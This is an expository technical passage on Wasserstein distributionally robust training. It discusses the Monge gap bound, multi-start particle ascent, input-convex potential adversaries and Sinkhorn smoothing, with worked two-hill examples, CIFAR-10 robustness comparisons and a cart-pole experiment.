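Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that $\varepsilon(\theta, T) \ge \gamma\, \mathcal{M}(T)$. An adversary who chooses distributions could choose $P_T$ and be penalised only for the optimal transport plan, so the average surrogate is at least $\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P_T, \hat P)$. The map $T$ gives the same expected loss but is penalised for its own longer moves. Subtracting the map's value from this lower bound leaves $\gamma\, \mathcal{M}(T)$.

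In one dimension, gradient ascent uses no more transport than necessary, because it keeps points in their original order. If two points climbing continuously met, the loss would push both equally, but the penalty would pull each towards its own starting point, so they would separate in the same order as before. With discrete steps, the same holds if the step size is at most $1/(L + 2\gamma)$. In two dimensions, this argument fails because points can go around each other.

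The paper's example has a loss with two hills, one of height 200 centred at $(6, 2)$ and one of height 500 centred at $(-6, -2)$:

$$\ell(x, y) = 200\, e^{-(x-6)^2/64 - (y-2)^2} + 500\, e^{-(x+6)^2/64 - (y+2)^2}.$$

Both hills are much wider horizontally than vertically. With $\gamma = 3$, ascent takes the data point $(-1, 1)$ to $(2.17, 1.98)$ on the lower hill, because that hill is closer vertically. It takes $(1, -1)$ to $(-3.96, -2.00)$ on the higher hill. The squared distances are 11.0 and 25.6. Swapping the destinations would change them to 17.8 and 10.2, which reduces their sum by 8.6. The Monge gap is the average reduction per point, 4.3, so the adversarial error is at least $3 \cdot 4.3 = 12.9$.

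We can also calculate the actual error. The table gives the loss minus the penalty.

| Destinations | Point $(-1, 1)$ | Point $(1, -1)$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ascent stops | 125.9 | 391.7 | 258.8 |
| The same two, swapped | 415.2 | 128.2 | 271.7 |
| Both at $(-3.96, -2.00)$ | 415.2 | 391.7 | 403.5 |
| Best for each point | 419.2 | 391.7 | 405.5 |

The swap gains exactly the 12.9 that the theorem guarantees and removes the gap, but the true error is 146.7. More than nine tenths of that error comes from one point being on the wrong hill rather than from wasted transport. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good adversary, and even a map that moves no data has a gap of zero.

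### Sharing destinations within a batch

The first remedy in the paper, multi-start particle ascent, lets data points use each other's discoveries. It processes a batch of $B$ training points as follows:

1. Start with the unperturbed points as the pool of candidate destinations.
2. For each data point, choose the candidate in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty. Several points may choose the same one.
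3. From each chosen candidate, take a number of gradient ascent steps, with the penalty still measured from the original data point. The results form the new pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, then choose from the pool once more.
5. Update the model's parameters at the chosen destinations.

In the example with two hills, the first choice already solves the problem. The point $(-1, 1)$ has a value of 34.3 without moving and 61.6 if it moves to $(1, -1)$, so the ascent starts from $(1, -1)$ and climbs the higher hill.

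After the final choice, no data point would have a higher penalised loss at another point's destination. When all the points have the same loss function, this implies cyclical monotonicity, by the same cancellation as before. But the choices also depend on the loss, so they can correct mistakes that permuting the destinations cannot.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues assume that the data distribution has positive density everywhere and that the loss is smooth. They prove that, for any $\gamma > 0$, the adversarial error on a large enough batch is at most a chosen tolerance with high probability. In such a batch, some data point already lies near almost every best destination, so the first step selects a point that is close to optimal, and gradient ascent can only improve on it. The theorem therefore guarantees little more than a random search among the data would.

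Such a search needs an enormous batch in high dimensions. For a tolerance of $\delta$ in $m$ dimensions, the required batch size grows at least as fast as $\delta^{-m/2}$. At that rate, halving the tolerance doubles the batch in two dimensions and multiplies it by $2^{1536}$ for the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour photograph.

For a small batch, the method can do worse than plain ascent, because a data point may jump to a candidate that looks better at first but leads to a lower peak than its own starting point would have. Doing the ascent before the first choice prevents this but loses the large-batch guarantee. In tests of both orders, the original one gave a lower error.

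### Maps with a convex potential

The second remedy is to learn one map for the whole data space and build cyclical monotonicity into it. By a classical theorem in convex analysis, a differentiable function's gradient is cyclically monotone exactly when the function is convex. On a line, this means that the slope of a convex function never decreases.

The adversary is therefore an input-convex neural network $\psi_\omega$, which outputs one number that is a convex function of its input. Each hidden layer adds a positive combination of the previous layer's outputs to a linear function of the original input, then applies a convex increasing function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^u)$. These operations all preserve convexity. The weights in the positive combination are exponentials of the network's parameters, so they are always positive. The last layer also adds a convex quadratic function of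 the input.

The adversary moves each data point $z$ to the gradient $T_\omega(z) = \nabla_z \psi_\omega(z)$, which standard software computes automatically. If $\psi_\omega(z) = \tfrac12 \lVert z \rVert^2$, every point stays where it is. Training starts with $\psi_\omega$ near this function. It then alternates between several ascent steps on the adversary's parameters $\omega$, to raise the average loss minus penalty over a batch, and one descent step on the model's parameters $\theta$ at the moved points.

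Unlike the first remedy, the learned map applies to data outside the batch, and training on one batch carries over to the next. But the search over $\omega$ is not concave, so it too can stop short of the global maximum. The best destination can also jump from one hill to another when the data point moves slightly. A network of softplus units gives a continuous map, so it can approximate such a jump only with a very steep transition.

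### Replacing the supremum with an average

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the search for a maximiser by making the adversary spread out each data point's mass. Their transport cost adds an entropy term that penalises concentrated plans. For a fixed $\gamma$, write $g(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)$. The adversary then chooses a distribution $q$ of destinations for $z_0$ and pays a temperature $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from a reference distribution $\nu$. The surrogate becomes

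$$\sup_q \left\{\mathbb{E}_q[g(Z)] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q, \nu)\right\} = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \nu}\left[e^{g(Z)/\tau}\right].$$

To see why, let $q^*$ have density proportional to $e^{g(z)/\tau}$ relative to $\nu$. Substituting this density shows that the adversary's objective equals the right-hand side minus $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q, q^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only at $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the adversary's best choice. Xu and Zhu's noisy ascent, described earlier, is meant to sample from a distribution of the same kind.

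As $\tau$ falls to zero, the log-average approaches the ordinary supremum $g_{\max}$, provided that $\nu$ covers the whole data space and the loss is continuous. An average of exponentials cannot exceed the largest one, so the smoothed value is at most $g_{\max}$. For the other direction, choose a small $\delta > 0$ and let $a > 0$ be the probability under $\nu$ of destinations with $g(z) \ge g_{\max} - \delta$. Keeping only these in the average gives

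$$g_{\max} - \delta + \tau \log a \;\le\; \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \nu}\left[e^{g(Z)/\tau}\right] \;\le\; g_{\max}.$$

The term $\tau \log a$ vanishes as $\tau$ goes to zero, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. For three equally likely destinations with values 1, 0.8 and 0, the smoothed value is 0.684 at $\tau = 1$, 0.903 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.989 at $\tau = 0.01$. The share of mass at the best destination is 46%, 88% and nearly 100%, respectively.

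With such a reference distribution, the smoothed surrogate is another lower bound on the supremum, so it does not make the certificate valid for the original adversary. It is the exact worst case for an adversary penalised for concentration, and Le and Malick extend their statistical guarantee to problems with entropy terms.

### Bias and sampling cost

For squared distance, one can combine the transport penalty with the reference measure. If that measure is spread evenly over the whole space, then up to a constant that vanishes as $\tau$ goes to zero, the surrogate is

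$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_u\left[e^{\ell(\theta; z_0 + u)/\tau}\right],$$

where $u$ is normal noise with variance $\tau/(2\gamma)$ in each coordinate. Training can now sample noisy copies of each data point instead of climbing from it. Without the constant, this value can lie above the supremum.

In the $\max(0, x)$ example, the noise can reach the peak that gradient ascent misses. For $\gamma = 10$, the supremum is 0.015, attained at $x = 0.04$.

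| Temperature $\tau$ | Smoothed surrogate | Distance from the data point to 0.04, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0326 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0161 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0150 | 7.1 |

Smoothing replaces the problem of finding the highest peak with that of sampling it. The lowest temperature gives the right answer only if one can compute the expectation, which depends mostly on samples near 0.04. Fewer than one sample in a trillion lands that far out. At the highest temperature, sampling is easy, but the surrogate is more than twice the supremum.

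Sampling also introduces bias. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. With a single sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving $\ell(\theta; z_0 + u)$. Training then adds random noise to the data, with no adversary. More samples reduce the bias but require more computation for each gradient.

Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by randomising the number of samples used at each step. Most steps use very few, and occasional steps use many to correct the bias of the rest. If the largest number is 1,024, the average is only 5.5, yet the gradient has the same expected value as with 1,024 samples every time. If the loss is bounded, and is convex and Lipschitz in the parameters, reaching ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times as many samples, compared with 1,000 times as many for the simple method.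 These rates are for a fixed temperature.

Linear regression shows what else smoothing changes. With fixed outputs and Euclidean distance, the smoothed surrogate for a residual $r$ is

$$\frac{\gamma r^2}{\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2} + \frac{\tau}{2} \log \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary surrogate, and the second is the regulariser that Wang and colleagues derive for this model, adapted here to squared distance. The ordinary surrogate is zero for every sufficiently small weight vector that fits the data perfectly. The smoothed surrogate favours the shortest of these vectors, because input noise still affects a model that fits every training point.

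### Tests on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on features that a frozen network extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack could move the test features by up to 8% of their average length. The convex-potential adversary gave slightly lower error than an unconstrained neural-network map at most attack sizes, and the same error at the largest. The unconstrained map did significantly worse on unperturbed features.

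The main experiment used neural networks trained on the images themselves and attacked within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs of the same classes), and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | New photographs | Corruptions | Monge gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
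| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 81.9% | | |
| Fixed radius | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 79.9% | 0.00081 | 659 s |
| Sinha and colleagues' ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 0.00080 | 1,320 s |
| Unconstrained map | 89.5% | 44.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 0.0033 | 11,051 s |
| Sinkhorn smoothing | 90.0% | 49.6% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.0014 | 6,241 s |
| Xu and Zhu's sampler | 91.0% | 50.4% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 0.0056 | 6,396 s |
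| Multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 83.2% | 0.00047 | 3,612 s |
| Convex potential | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 s |

Plain ascent raises accuracy under attack from almost nothing to 49%, even though its search is unreliable. The convex potential adds another nine percentage points, and multi-start ascent adds nearly six. Smoothing adds less than one point and takes nearly five times as long to train. The published table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

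The new methods beat the other robust methods on the new photographs, but ordinary training beats every robust method by at least 4.5 points. On corrupted images, ordinary training is better at the two mildest of five severity levels and worse at the most severe, where it scores 68.4% and multi-start ascent scores 74.5%.

The paper says that the convex-potential method trained faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but in its own table plain ascent took a third of the time. The main limitation it lists is the amount of computation, since multi-start ascent compares every data point in a batch with every candidate and the convex potential needs a second network.

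They also see the Monge gaps as support for their theory, because the two most robust networks had the smallest gaps. The other methods do not follow this pattern. Xu and Zhu's sampler had the largest gap but came third under AutoAttack.

The distances between images also give reason to doubt that wasted transport explains the gains. If no image moves by more than $r$ and all images are at least $2r$ apart, moving one image to another's destination takes a distance of at least $r$. No reassignment then saves anything, so the gap is zero. If training moves images by at most 0.5, like the test attack, a reassignment can help only for images less than 1 apart, which differ by less than 2% of the pixel range in root-mean-square terms. Near-duplicates or much longer training moves could produce a positive gap, but further tests would be needed to show that closing it makes the network robust.

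The comparison with the unconstrained map is better evidence for the convex potential. Both methods learn one map for all images, and the convex version is 13 points more accurate under AutoAttack. However, the convex network also had a special initialisation and an adaptive step size, which may account for part of the difference.

Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the result. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.4 points lower than under a projected-gradient attack for the convex-potential network, compared with 3.6 points for plain ascent. The authors say this "certifies" genuine robustness, which is too strong. Close agreement between two attacks makes misleading gradients less likely, but another attack could still find errors that both missed.

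### Changing the physics of a pole

The control experiment again involves balancing a pole on a cart. Sinha and colleagues' adversary shifted the states that the agent observed, whereas the adversary here changes the pole's mass and length. Training samples the mass between 0.05 and 0.2 and the length between 0.25 and 0.75, with $\gamma = 1$. Each test result is an average over 1,000 attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

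The agent trained with a convex potential balanced the pole longest in every environment, and the one trained with multi-start ascent came second. The convex potential's gains over plain ascent were especially large when the pole was heavier or shorter, or gravity stronger, than in the training range. Xu and Zhu's sampler was the best of the remaining methods.

This experiment fits the theory better than the image tests do. The adversary works in two dimensions, where a batch can cover the space, and there are no labels to separate the data into classes. However, the penalty may have had little effect. At $\gamma = 1$, the penalty for moving between opposite corners of the training range is only $0.15^2 + 0.5^2 \approx 0.27$. If each balanced step earns a reward of 1, this is less than the reward lost when the pole falls one step earlier.
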